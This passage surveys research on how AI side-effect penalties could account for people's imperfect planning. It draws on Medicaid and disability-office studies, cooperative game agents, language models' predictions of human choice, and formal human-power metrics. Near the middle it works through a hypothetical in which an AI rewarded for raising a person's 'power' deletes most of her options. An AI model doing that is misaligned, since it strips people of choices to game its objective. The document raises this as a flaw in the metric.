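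The researchers fitted a model to each player's moves. It simulates a player who looks ahead along promising sequences of moves, drops poor ones and sometimes overlooks a pattern on the board. Planning depth is the length of the best sequence found by the time the search stops. Thirty people played against a computer in five sessions. In later sessions they planned further ahead and overlooked less, although they also played faster. Their strength rose by about 90 points on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. The researchers attribute 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights. Planning depth also rose with experience, and oversights fell, among 1,000 users of a phone app who had each played at least 100 games.

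The trend in planning depth is more trustworthy than the estimated depths. The model estimates that most players plan four to six moves ahead, which is more than the players reported and more than earlier studies found. Van Opheusden and colleagues explain that the model plans later moves only loosely and often keeps searching after further search would no longer change its choice.

Unlike practice, more time to think didn't improve people's play. Another 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, and they planned further ahead when they had longer. But they also overlooked more at the longest limit, which may have cancelled the benefit of planning further. A bystander with all afternoon to find a new route may likewise overlook the sign beside the door.

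In a New York University press release republished by Medical Xpress (2023), Wei Ji Ma, who worked on the study, said that researchers still need to "connect planning in the laboratory to planning in real life." The laboratory findings may not apply to commuters on the Underground, who get less feedback than players do. A player faces a new position at every turn and soon finds out whether her move was a mistake, but a commuter who takes the same train every day never sees how long the other one would have taken. Years of experience may therefore not narrow her planning gap until something makes her try another route.

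### When the next office is full

Londoners whose routes were blocked lost a few minutes, but people who depend on public benefits can lose an income when an option closes. The US Social Security Administration runs field offices where staff help people apply for disability benefits. When an office closes, people can still apply and can get help at the next nearest office. In *Who Is Screened Out?*, Deshpande and Li (2019) measured what happened in the areas around closed offices.

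After the offices closed, applications fell by 10%, or 3.3 per zip code per quarter, and the number of people awarded benefits fell by 16%, or 2.6 per zip code per quarter. The fall in recipients persisted. Deshpande and Li present evidence that the timing of the closings was effectively random, which supports treating these changes as effects of the closings rather than declines that were about to happen anyway.

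Most of the people who dropped out did not have weak claims. The percentages imply that a zip code normally had about 33 applications and 16 awards per quarter, so roughly half of applicants succeeded. If the whole fall in awards came from people who no longer applied, almost four in five of those people would have succeeded. The share would be lower if some of the fall came from people who applied without help and did it badly, as it may have, but those people missed out on benefits too.

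Nichols and Zeckhauser proposed in 1982 that such obstacles might do good, because a tedious application process puts off people who can earn well with their time and so leaves the money for those who need it most. Deshpande and Li show in an appendix that the same kind of model can give the opposite result if the process is hard to understand instead of merely slow. The closings most affected people with little education and people with moderately severe conditions, so the harder route didn't simply filter out those who could do without the benefit.

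Not all of the 16% should be put down to poor planning, however, because crowding at neighbouring offices appears to have mattered more than longer journeys or the difficulty of getting information. An ideal planner would also have to wait in a longer queue, so her optimal value would fall too. A side-effect penalty could still miss this loss if it calculated each person's best alternative separately. The next office may be a good substitute for one applicant, but if everyone goes there it becomes crowded, which also leaves the people who already used it worse off. To predict this, the AI has to model all the bystanders together, however well each of them plans.

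### Qualified, and removed anyway

In Arkansas, many people lost Medicaid coverage that they were entitled to keep. Medicaid is the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. From June 2018, Arkansas required recipients aged 30 to 49 to work 80 hours a month, do another approved activity such as job training, or qualify for an exemption. Those who needed to report had to do so online every month, and they lost coverage if they failed to report or to meet the requirement for three months.

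Sommers, Goldman and colleagues (2019), in *Medicaid Work Requirements*, surveyed low-income adults by telephone at the end of 2018 and compared the answers with a survey from 2016. Their 5,955 respondents lived in Arkansas and in three other southern states without such a rule. This is the share with Medicaid or a subsidised plan from the public insurance marketplace, through which Arkansas covered many of its recipients:

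| Group | 2016 | 2018 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas, aged 30–49 | 70.5% | 63.7% | −6.8 |
| Arkansas, other ages | 51.8% | 55.7% | +3.9 |
| Other states, aged 30–49 | 59.0% | 60.4% | +1.4 |
| Other states, other ages | 46.2% | 44.9% | −1.3 |

Relative to other ages, coverage among people aged 30 to 49 fell by 10.7 points in Arkansas and rose by 2.7 points in the other states. The difference, 13.4 points, is the estimated effect of the rule. It allows for anything that affected a whole state or a whole age group. After adjusting for education, sex and similar factors, Sommers and colleagues put the effect at 13.2 points. The margin of error is wide, from 3.2 to 23.3, but the state's own records give a similar figure. Nearly 17,000 people had lost Medicaid by December, about 12% of the estimated 140,000 low-income adults in the age group. Many of those who lost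 it didn't find other cover, since the share of people without any insurance rose by an estimated 7.1 points.

Most of this loss was avoidable. Only 3.9% of the people aged 30 to 49 in the Arkansas sample said they were doing nothing that met the requirement or exempted them, which corresponds to about 5,500 people. Even if all of them lost their insurance, more than 11,000 others lost it although they qualified to keep it. An AI that assumed everyone would find out about the rule, get online and report correctly would have predicted at most a third of the real loss. This calculation relies on what people said about themselves in a survey that only 14% of those contacted completed, and the state may have defined disability more strictly than respondents did. Still, none of the other studies comes as close to measuring how much a planning gap grew when an easy route closed.

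The survey also suggests why people failed. A third of those aged 30 to 49 with coverage had heard nothing about the rule. Among people in that age group who had coverage or no insurance at all, 44% were unsure whether it applied to them. Only about half of the people the state had told to report did so regularly. The most common reason for not reporting was that they thought they weren't meeting the requirement. Judging by their other answers, all 22 respondents who gave this reason were in fact meeting it, so they had the information they needed but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

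Another 32% of those who didn't report said that they had no internet access. This is partly a physical limit. Someone could have got round it by thinking to use a library computer, but better reasoning wouldn't have given her a connection at home. The state began allowing people to report by telephone in late December, after thousands had lost their cover. Only a small number of people were asked the reporting questions, so these percentages are rough.

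Two thirds of recipients never had to report, because the state could confirm from its own records that they worked or had a disability. They kept their insurance without having to notice or understand anything. Even so, *Medicaid Work Requirements In Arkansas*, by Sommers, Chen and colleagues, reports that 18,000 adults had lost coverage by April 2019, by which time a court had put the rule on hold.

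### Who gets a second try

Education mattered in both benefit programmes. People without a high-school diploma were less likely to know about the Arkansas rule than those who had been to college. Men were less likely to know than women, and adults under 30, whom the rule didn't yet cover, were less likely to know than those it covered. Travel cards don't record these details, so the Underground study can't show whether the commuters who found better routes were better educated or had more routes to choose from.

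The chance to learn from mistakes differed even more. A commuter who tries a bad route arrives late, knows why, and can go back to the old one the next morning. An Arkansas resident who didn't know about the reports could miss three of them and then learn from a letter that she had lost her insurance. Somebody may apply for disability benefits only once in her life, so she gets no practice.

A model of the average person would hide these differences. An AI that assumed every Arkansas resident in the age group had a 12% chance of losing coverage could predict the total correctly, but it could not tell that one person needed a telephone line, another needed to hear about the rule, and a third needed to hear that she already qualified.

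## Do AI systems overestimate the people around them?

A forecast that assumed everyone in Arkansas would report correctly would have missed most of the people who lost their insurance. Research on side-effect penalties doesn't show whether real AI systems make forecasts like that. Alizadeh Alamdari et al. and Klassen et al. tested their penalties for bystanders in grids, simulated kitchens and small planning problems. It is unclear whether any deployed product contains such a penalty.

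Many AI systems that now act on people's behalf are agents built on language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. These agents can also use software, for example to edit files or send emails. Such an agent implicitly judges what other people could still achieve, normally without computing a $V^*$ for anybody. Suppose a manager asks an agent to tidy a shared folder, and it moves the invoices to a new subfolder without telling anyone. It has acted as if her colleagues will find them, although it may never have estimated whether they will. Researchers can find out what an agent assumes only by asking it for predictions or by watching what it does.

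The agent could be wrong about a colleague in three ways that are easy to confuse. It may misjudge her as a partner, for example by waiting for her to start a chapter of their joint report that she thinks is the agent's job. It may mispredict her choice, expecting her to use the search box when she will ask the person at the next desk. Or it may misjudge what she can still achieve, concluding that she can still pay a supplier by Friday when she won't find the invoice in time.

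A penalty based on $V^*$ makes only the mistake about Friday, which can occur without the others. If the person at the next desk knows where the invoices are, being wrong about the search box does no harm. But an agent could correctly predict whom she will ask and not foresee that he is on holiday. Researchers have tested how well AI systems judge partners and predict choices, but the nearest evidence on how well they estimate what people can still achieve after a change concerns exam questions.

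### Partners in a cooking game

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) ran an influential test of partners in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. They built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it for 20 points.

"On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination" explains why assuming a perfect player is safer in competition than in cooperation. In its competitive example, the AI plans for a perfect opponent and expects 3 points, but gets 7 because the opponent makes a mistake. In its cooperative example, the AI tries for 8 points that depend on its partner's best move, but the partner makes a different move and they get 1.

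Carroll and colleagues trained one agent through play with copies of itself, and others through play within a small group of AI agents. A planning program worked out a nearly optimal plan for both cooks, took one step and planned again. They trained another agent with a model of human play. For each of five kitchens, they recorded about 16 games between people and trained the model to imitate the play in roughly half of them.

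The agents without a human model scored very well with partners like themselves but much worse with a simulated human, a second imitation model made from the rest of the recordings. The agent trained with the human model did considerably better with the simulated human. Sixty people then each played with one of the trained agents. The one trained with the human model scored highest in three kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two. Carroll and colleagues plotted the scores for each kitchen but did not list them. The overall advantage was statistically significant over both the agent trained with copies of itself (p = 0.01) and the group-trained one (p < 0.01). These results exclude games in which people did nothing or seemed more interested in testing the AI than in cooking. With those games included, the advantage over the agent trained with copies of itself was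 not quite significant (p = 0.06).

Some of these failures did not come from overestimating people. An agent trained with copies of itself learns to expect its own habits. In a ring-shaped kitchen, these agents usually expected everyone to go round in the same direction and kept colliding with people who didn't, though neither direction was more rational. The planning program is a better example of overestimation, because much of its drop in score seemed to come from expecting people to move optimally when they were much slower.

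Using a human model didn't always help. A planner did well when it had the exact model of its simulated partner, but often got stuck in loops and scored very little when it had the imitation model made from the other recordings. The human model also helped less with real people than in simulation, possibly because people adapted to the agents, for example by learning to keep out of their way.

Later work trained agents for a wider range of partners. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent trained with a varied pool of skilled partners. When its partner wanted to make tomato soup, the agent ignored this and helped produce worthless mixtures of onions and tomatoes. The paper's remedy is to train agents with partners who have such preferences, even if the preferences lower the score. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*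 (2023), 25 people played with four agents in the ring-shaped kitchen. Only one agent, CoMeDi, scored significantly better than 3.25, the average people achieved with an expert human partner.

An AI that cooperates with a person loses points when that person fails, so it has a reason to correct its estimates of what people can do. An AI that locks a bystander out of a clinic loses no points unless its objective already counts her failure. AI systems may therefore get better at judging their partners' abilities without getting better at judging bystanders'.

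### Predicting which gamble people take

In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked five language models to predict people's choices between gambles, such as a certain $5 or an even chance of $10. The analysis covered 9,831 problems, each answered by at least 15 people. They compared the predictions with people's real choices and with the option that had the higher expected value, which is the average payout over many plays.

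These are the correlations when the models reasoned step by step before answering:

| Whose answers | Correlation with people's choices | Correlation with the higher expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| People | – | 0.48 |

GPT-4o predicted that people would nearly always take the gamble with the higher expected value, but they took it less often. Reasoning made the predictions much more rational but not much more accurate. It raised the correlation between GPT-4-Turbo's predictions and expected value from 0.41 to 0.93, but raised their correlation with people's choices only from 0.60 to 0.64. Without reasoning, GPT-4-Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities altogether. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys,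 its answers were less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

Part of this could come from how the question was asked. If 60% of people take the better gamble, the best guess about any one person is that she will take it, so a series of good guesses makes people look more consistent than they are. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by also asking the models what share of people would choose each option. The correlations with expected value were only slightly lower.

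The people in the study may not have been making mistakes. Someone who takes a certain $5 over a 60% chance of $10 gives up a dollar of expected value, but she may need the $5 for her bus fare, in which case she has no planning gap. The people could also see everything relevant, because Liu and colleagues left out problems with hidden probabilities. The results therefore show that the models mispredicted people's choices, but not whether the models account for people's ignorance or failed searches.

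In a second experiment, the models had to use people's choices to infer what they wanted. They ranked 47 decisions, such as a choice between one sweet and two others, by how strongly each suggested that the person liked a particular sweet. With reasoning, GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.97 with people's ranking. Both were close to the ranking that follows from assuming that people choose rationally.

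People seem to overestimate each other in a similar way, so human reviewers could find the error hard to spot. Suppose a visitor looks at the keypad on a clinic's back door and leaves. An AI might infer that she didn't much want to go in, and a reviewer might find this convincing even if she left because she couldn't open the door.

### Newer models

A strategic game gave a similar result with somewhat newer models. In the "beauty contest", each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to a fixed fraction of the average, such as two thirds, wins. If the others choose at random, the average is about 50 and the best answer is 33. If they all work this out, the best answer is 22, and further reasoning lowers it towards zero. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* reports that language models expected too much reasoning from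 their opponents, whether first-year students or experienced scientists. The models often played "too smart" and lost. They included Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, according to The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds*.

An agent might predict a person by working out what it would do in her place, so how language models themselves make choices is relevant. Two studies from 2026 examine this. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced or larger models gave more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, but that advanced large models often gave rational answers in tasks about beliefs. An agent that used itself as a stand-in for a flatmate might therefore predict her tastes better than her mistaken beliefs about where the flour is.

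In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, choose between standard and premium versions of products such as jam. Some prompts presented the purchase as a treat or an upgrade, and others as a routine errand. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose the premium product when the purchase was presented as a treat or an upgrade, and people shift in the same direction. However, the theory that Sun and colleagues tested also predicts that people who think of a purchase as a treat will care less about price and more about quality. The models showed both changes in only 26% of the combinations of model and prompt type where both could be measured.

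A model can therefore choose as people do in one situation but respond differently from them when the price or quality changes. This is a problem for estimating side effects, because the AI has to predict how people will respond to a change it hasn't made yet. Larger models and models that reasoned first weren't reliably less sensitive to the wording, so new models don't necessarily behave more rationally.

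The gambling experiments and these newer studies don't require a model to predict that someone won't know about a change or will give up after checking one cupboard. The simulated homes of Zhang and colleagues come closer, since GPT-5.4 rarely helped in time when somebody was looking in the wrong place. But it may have recognised the person's mistake and still failed to act, so the low success rate doesn't show that it overestimated anyone.

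### Training on human choices

If general-purpose models mispredict people, one remedy is to train a model on what people have done. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) did this with a language model in *Centaur*. The version published in *Nature*, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), describes training data from 160 psychological experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than existing cognitive models did.

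The improvement can be modest. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) reports that, on a task in which people make two linked choices, Centaur's prediction error was 0.51, compared with 0.59 for a model built for that task. Centaur therefore typically gave the option a person chose a probability of about 60%, and the specialised model about 56%.

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, point out that predicting a person's next choice is easier than simulating that person. Suppose someone keeps choosing the better of two options and switches when the other becomes better. A program that always predicts a repeat of her last choice will be right nearly every time. But if the program has to make the choices itself, it never switches.

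Centaur had a similar problem. In one test, the first option paid out 80% of the time and the second 20%, and the odds reversed after 50 rounds. When Centaur played alone, it adjusted only weakly on average, and in some runs it never switched. In this test, Namazova and colleagues compared Centaur with a standard learning model, not real people. They also compared it with human data on a card-sorting task that wasn't in its training. Players had to work out an unstated rule, which then changed without warning. Centaur stuck to the old rule more often than people did and made more mistakes after finding the right one.

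An AI deciding whether to move the flour needs a simulation of this kind. It has to predict what the flatmate will do before she opens any cupboards, so it has no new choices of hers to learn from. If its model of her adapted too slowly, it would underestimate her and probably overestimate the harm. Centaur may overestimate people in other ways. Science (2025) reported criticism that it can recall too many digits and respond with superhuman reaction times. A simulated visitor might therefore remember a door code that a real one would forget.

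Another criticism is that Centaur doesn't explain how people think. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that it is on the way to becoming a model of behaviour without cognition. A side-effect penalty might need only a model of behaviour, but that model would have to work in situations unlike its training data, where an account of how people think could help. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) found Centaur's simulations useful in a task closely related to its training experiments. The paper says that distance from the training data probably matters and recommends using human participants when it is large. A clinic with a blocked door is much further from Centaur's training experiments than the paper's task is.

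### Judging what people can do

In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked more than 20 language models how difficult exam questions would be for students. They compared the answers with difficulty ratings based on real students' results. The roughly 4,200 questions came from a US medical licensing exam, Cambridge English reading tests, and the reading, writing and maths parts of the SAT, a US college admission test.

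The more advanced models rated the questions as too easy, so they overestimated what the students could do. They were also poor at telling which questions were harder, with an average rank correlation of 0.28 with the real difficulties. GPT-4.1 did best at 0.44, while the newer GPT-5 scored 0.34. An AI that was this poor at ranking routes through a building by difficulty could close off the easiest one.

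One explanation is that the models themselves found the questions too easy. Among the third of medical questions that were hardest for humans, 70% were answered correctly by over 90% of the models. Telling a model to answer like a weak student usually changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point. On the SAT maths questions, GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 92.4% to 91.4%. The models also had the correct answers when they rated the difficulty, which may have made the questions seem easier. An AI that knows the code for the clinic's back door may similarly struggle to imagine a visitor who doesn't know it.

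GPT-5's correlation rose from 0.34 to 0.47 when Li and colleagues averaged its ratings across different imagined levels of student ability. They attribute the increase to random errors cancelling out, since the models imitated individual levels poorly. They didn't give the models examples of real students' mistakes, which might have improved the ratings.

These results show that language models can misjudge what people are able to do, but they don't show that the models misjudge how much people lose when something changes. If a model overestimates people by the same amount before and after a door closes, the error cancels out of the estimated loss, just as an unchanged planning gap does. Researchers could test this directly by describing a place before and after a change, asking a model what share of people would reach their goal in each case, and comparing the predicted fall with the real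 one.

A fair test would need a change that took place after the language model's training ended. Surveys and state records show how many people lost coverage in Arkansas, but those results have been public since 2019, so the model might simply reproduce them from its training data.

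## Can a penalty be based on how people actually behave?

If an AI could predict how many people would still reach the clinic after it blocked the main door, its side-effect penalty could use that prediction directly. It would count the fall in a person's behavioural value instead of the fall in her optimal value. In the formula, an average over the actions she might take, weighted by how likely each one is, replaces the value of the best action:

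$$V^*(s) = \max_a Q^*(s,a), \qquad V^{\pi}(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

$\pi$ is the hard part because the AI has to know what she would do for each goal she might have, including in situations that its own actions would create.

### Softmax choice

The usual first approximation is softmax choice, or Boltzmann rationality. It assumes that a person picks action $a$ with probability

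$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{\beta Q(s,b)}}$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the value she expects from the action and $\beta$ is the rationality parameter. At a $\beta$ of zero she chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows she picks the best action almost every time. If one action is worth 1 and another 0, the odds that she picks the better one are $e^{\beta}$ to 1. At a $\beta$ of 2 that is 7.4 to 1, or 88%. If the second action is worth 0.9, she picks the better one only 55% of the time, so she makes cheap mistakes often and expensive ones rarely.

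This is a reasonable model of someone who roughly knows what her options are worth, but it works badly for options she doesn't know about. Suppose a visitor to the clinic can use the main door, use the back entrance or go home. Each entrance is worth 0.95 to her and going home is worth nothing. If the formula uses these true values and $\beta$ is 2, she gets in with probability 0.88 before the AI blocks the main door and 0.83 afterwards. The estimated loss is about 0.06, but the real loss was 0.855. Lowering $\beta$ hardly helps. Even at zero the estimated loss is only 0.16, because a visitor who chooses blindly between the back entrance and going home still picks the back entrance half the time. The model needs to use her beliefs about what each door is worth, which can differ from the true values.

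### A measure of power built on behaviour

Heitzig and Potham's 2025 metric of human power separates a person's beliefs from the facts. The values $Q^m$ represent what she expects, and she makes her choices based on them. The values $V^e$ are the robot's estimate of how often those choices succeed. The robot doesn't know her goal and doesn't try to guess it, so it repeats the calculation for every goal on a list.

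A goal $g$ is a set of states, such as all the states in which the flatmate is holding the flour at noon. She earns a reward of 1 when the world enters that set. No state in the set can lead to another one in it, so she can't earn the reward twice. Apart from discounting, the value of a goal is therefore the probability of reaching it.

For a single person, the robot first works out what she expects from each action:

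$$Q^m(s,g,a) = \min_{a_r \in \mathcal{A}_r(s)} \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[U(s',g) + \gamma V^m(s',g)\big]$$

Here $U(s',g)$ is 1 if the next state is in the goal and 0 otherwise, and $V^m$ is the average of $Q^m$ over the actions she might take. The set $\mathcal{A}_r(s)$ contains every action the robot hasn't ruled out by an earlier commitment. The minimum means she expects the robot to do whatever is worst for her. If other people are present, she also has fixed beliefs about them, such as which side of the road they drive on.

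Her policy mixes habit with limited deliberation:

$$\pi(s,g) = \nu\,\pi^0(s,g) + (1-\nu)\,\text{softmax}_{\beta}\big(Q^m(s,g,\cdot)\big)$$

With probability $\nu$ she does what she usually does, $\pi^0$, and otherwise she chooses by softmax. The robot then estimates how often this policy succeeds, given what the robot itself plans to do, $\pi_r$, instead of the worst it could do:

$$V^e(s,g) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi,\; a_r \sim \pi_r,\; s'}\big[U(s',g) + \gamma V^e(s',g)\big]$$

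Her power is the logarithm of the sum of these success rates, each raised to a power $\zeta$:

$$W(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} V^e(s,g)^{\zeta}$$

If a person can reach any of $k$ goals for certain, $W$ is $\log_2 k$, so $2^W$ is an effective number of goals. An exponent $\zeta$ above 1 gives more weight to reliable goals. For example, when $\zeta$ is 2, a person who can choose between two certain outcomes has two effective goals, but a person who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, has $4 \times (1/2)^2 = 1$.

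The metric gives the right answer for the clinic and the archive if the designer supplies the right success rates. It requires a goal for every way that events can turn out, so the calculation below adds the goal of staying at home, which always succeeds. With $\zeta$ at 2, one person's loss of power in bits is:

| Action | If she plans optimally | If she behaves as in the example |
|---|---|---|
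| A: block the clinic's main door | 0 | 0.91 |
| B: lock the route to the archive | 0.61 | less than 0.001 |

The 2025 model would not have produced those success rates on its own. In its main version, people observe the whole state, so the visitor would know the door code. A designer could still fit the 10% success rate by assuming that about 89% of visitors go home out of habit when they find the main door shut. But then posting the code would make no difference in the model unless the designer also specified how a notice changes habits. The paper's supplement offers a better solution, in which each person's choices depend on her memory of what she has observed, much like the histories that Klassen and colleagues used in the kitchen example.

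The pessimistic minimum in $Q^m$ is a problem for anyone who wants accurate predictions. Heitzig and Potham say they chose it for the incentives it creates, not for realism. Suppose a robot can do task A or task B, a person wants one of them, and she can press either of two buttons. If the robot commits to a labelled button for each task, she presses the right one 88% of the time at a $\beta$ of 2 and has 1.55 effective goals. If the buttons have no labels, she has to guess and has only 0.5 effective goals. The metric therefore gives the robot a reason to label the buttons, whereas the AI at the clinic had no reason to post the code. But the same minimum assumes she will treat a door as locked whenever the robot might lock it, when a real person would probably try the handle. A side-effect penalty based on this model could therefore underestimate what people can do around a robot that has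 made few promises.

When several people are affected, the robot's reward for a state is

$$U_r = -\Big(\sum_h 2^{-\xi W_h}\Big)^{\eta}$$

where $\xi$ sets how strongly the robot favours people with little power and $\eta$, which is above 1, discourages it from trading one moment's power for another's. With $\xi$ at 1, no gain to somebody who already has at least one binary choice can make up for taking away another person's last one. Among people with many options the trade-off is milder. Taking one option from a person who has $k$ of them requires giving at least two to somebody else with $k$, or at least five to somebody with $2k$. Total power can therefore fall even if a change opens more options than it closes.

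### How many options are best?

More options never hurt an optimal planner, but they can reduce a person's power under this metric. Suppose she faces a menu of $k$ actions, each of which is certain to achieve a different goal. Whatever she wants, one action is worth 1 to her and the other $k-1$ are worth 0. Without habits, she picks the right one with probability

$$p = \frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + k - 1}$$

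All $k$ goals have this success rate, so she has $k\,p^{\zeta}$ effective goals. The natural logarithm of this number is $\ln k + \zeta\beta - \zeta \ln(e^{\beta} + k - 1)$. Treating $k$ as continuous and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{1}{k} = \frac{\zeta}{e^{\beta} + k - 1} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad k^* = \frac{e^{\beta} - 1}{\zeta - 1}$$

For $\beta = 2$ and $\zeta = 2$ the best size is 6.4, or six in whole options.

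| Options on the menu | Chance of picking the right one | Effective goals | Effective goals for an optimal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 1.55 | 2 |
| 6 | 60% | 2.13 | 6 |
| 20 | 28% | 1.57 | 20 |

By this measure, twenty options are hardly better than two, but that result depends on the exponent $\zeta$ as well as on her mistakes. If $\zeta$ were 1, six options would give 3.6 effective goals and twenty would give 5.6, and adding options would always help a little. Long menus score badly only because the designer chose an exponent that favors a few reliable options over many unreliable ones.

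Deleting fourteen of the twenty options would therefore raise the person's power by 0.44 bits. Her chance of success would rise from 28% to 60% for the six remaining goals and fall to zero for the other fourteen. An AI that earned credit for increasing her power would have a reason to delete the options, and a penalty on losses of total power wouldn't discourage it.

An AI could also make the menu easier by sorting the options instead of deleting some, but only if it can choose more than the menu's length. If it sorted the twenty options into five groups of four, the person would first choose a group and then an item. Once she is in the right group, she picks the right item 71% of the time. If she foresees this, the right group is worth 0.71 to her and she chooses it 51% of the time, so she succeeds 36% of the time overall. Ignoring the small delay from the extra step, that gives 2.6 effective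 goals, more than the best unsorted menu.

### One locked door

Heitzig and Potham tested the 2025 metric in a small grid with one robot and one simulated human. A locked door that the human couldn't open blocked the way to the goal. The robot didn't know which cell the human wanted to reach, so every open cell counted as a possible goal. The robot's only reward came from the human's power. In all five training runs, each with a different random seed, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

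The experiment shows that a robot can learn a useful sequence of actions from this reward without knowing the person's goal. It doesn't test whether modelling her behaviour matters, because opening the only door helps nearly any kind of person. An optimal planner can't reach the cells behind a locked door either, so a robot that scored her by $V^*$ would have had the same reason to fetch the key. The simulated human was also a good planner. She learned her routes with extra rewards for moving towards the goal, and by the end of training explored at random only about 10% of the time.

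To separate the two ways of scoring, the grid would need at least two routes to the same place, one obvious and one that only a careful planner would find. The robot would have to close one of them. Researchers could then train one robot with $V^*$ and another with $V^e$ and compare how often people reached their goals afterwards. Nobody, including Heitzig and Potham, seems to have published such a comparison.

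### Axioms without a fixed model of people

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, August 2026) presents a later version of the theory that no longer depends on any particular account of human decisions. It takes as given a goal-conditioned policy, a rule for how a person acts in each situation for each goal she might have. The mixture of habit and softmax is now only an example in an appendix, and a designer could replace it with a model trained on data.

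In place of the old choices of formula, the paper states axioms, conditions that a reasonable measure should meet, and proves which formulas satisfy them. The first group concerns a person's capability for a single goal. It leaves some freedom, and Heitzig and Potham choose the simplest formula that fits:

$$C(s,g) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } g \\ \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[C(s',g)\big] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

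unless events have ended without reaching the goal, when $C$ is 0. The expectation uses the person's modelled policy, so $C$ is a discounted probability that she succeeds. The second group of axioms pins down how to combine capabilities across goals. For example, delaying every goal equally shouldn't change which of two situations gives her more power, and this leads to the exponent $\zeta$. If she takes part in two unrelated activities, her power should be the sum of her power in each, and this leads to the logarithm. The result is

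$$I(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C(s,g)^{\zeta}$$

which has the same form as the 2025 metric. None of the axioms says how people behave. The whole difference between a person and an ideal planner sits in the policy that the designer supplies.

Two of the axioms matter a good deal for side effects. One treats all goals alike, so seeing a doctor counts as much as reaching a particular vending machine. The other requires that power rise when capability moves from a harder goal to an easier one. Suppose an AI lowers a person's chance of getting a benefit she needs from 30% to 20% and raises her chance of finding a parking space from 70% to 80%. With $\zeta$ at 2, the sum of the squared chances rises from 0.58 to 0.68. Such a measure is a poor fit for people who depend on goals they already find hard to reach. The paper mentions that a designer could weight goals by how likely people are to have them,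 but an urgent need like hers may be rare, and would then get little weight.

The 2026 paper also proves a lower bound on power in terms of empowerment, which measures how much a person's choices can influence later states. In a one-step choice where each end state is a separate goal, $\zeta$ is 1 and the person is fully rational, power is at least as large as empowerment. For a larger $\zeta$, power is at least as large as a version of empowerment that subtracts uncertainty about the outcome. The inequality can fail when the person is boundedly rational. With the menu of twenty certain outcomes, empowerment is $\log_2 20$, or 4.3 bits, whoever is choosing. Power is also 4.3 bits for an optimal planner, but 0.65 bits for a person with a $\beta$ of 2.

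Allowing for mistakes also gives the AI a reason to ask before it acts. In another example, a person orders one of two tasks and says the wrong thing 10% of the time. With her discount factor at 0.99, an AI that maximises her immediate power asks for confirmation once, which raises her capability from 0.89 to 0.96 by the paper's formula. Asking a second time would lose more through delay and mistaken answers to the question than it would gain. An AI that assumed she was an optimal planner would have no reason to ask, because an optimal planner never gives the wrong order.

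Heitzig and Potham announced a companion paper with methods for larger environments and empirical tests, but it doesn't appear to have come out by early November 2026. In a different follow-up, *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove a bound that doesn't require the person to be rational. Whatever policy she follows, her power sets a minimum for her empowerment, and that minimum rises with her power.

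High empowerment doesn't guarantee that a person will get what she wants. If somebody rewires every button in a lift to a different floor, the passenger's choice still determines where the lift goes, so her empowerment is as high as ever. But she never reaches the floor she wants by pressing its button. In simulations of random one-step environments, the measures that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared agreed on the best state only about half the time. The human in those simulations was modelled, and they point out that their results apply to a real person only as far as the model of her is accurate.

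### No trading between goals

Non-obstruction is a stricter way to use the same kind of human model. It is a criterion for deciding whether switching on an AI leaves people able to pursue what they want. Let $\pi_g$ be the policy a person would follow if she had goal $g$, with whatever planning ability she has. The AI is non-obstructive for a set of goals $S$ if

$$V_g^{\pi_g}(\text{AI on}) \;\ge\; V_g^{\pi_g}(\text{AI off}) \qquad \text{for every } g \in S$$

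Both sides of the comparison use the policy she would follow, so the penalty depends on her planning ability, as the power metrics do. If she would never find the back entrance, its existence doesn't reduce the AI's penalty for blocking the front one.

Unlike non-obstruction, the power metrics add up the results for all the goals, so a gain on one can offset a loss on another. Blocking the main door takes about 0.89 from the visitor's sum when $\zeta$ is 2, but giving her one new goal that she is certain to reach adds 1, however trivial the goal. Non-obstruction rules out this trade because the clinic is in the set of goals and she is now less able to reach it. It also rules out cutting the menu from twenty options to six.

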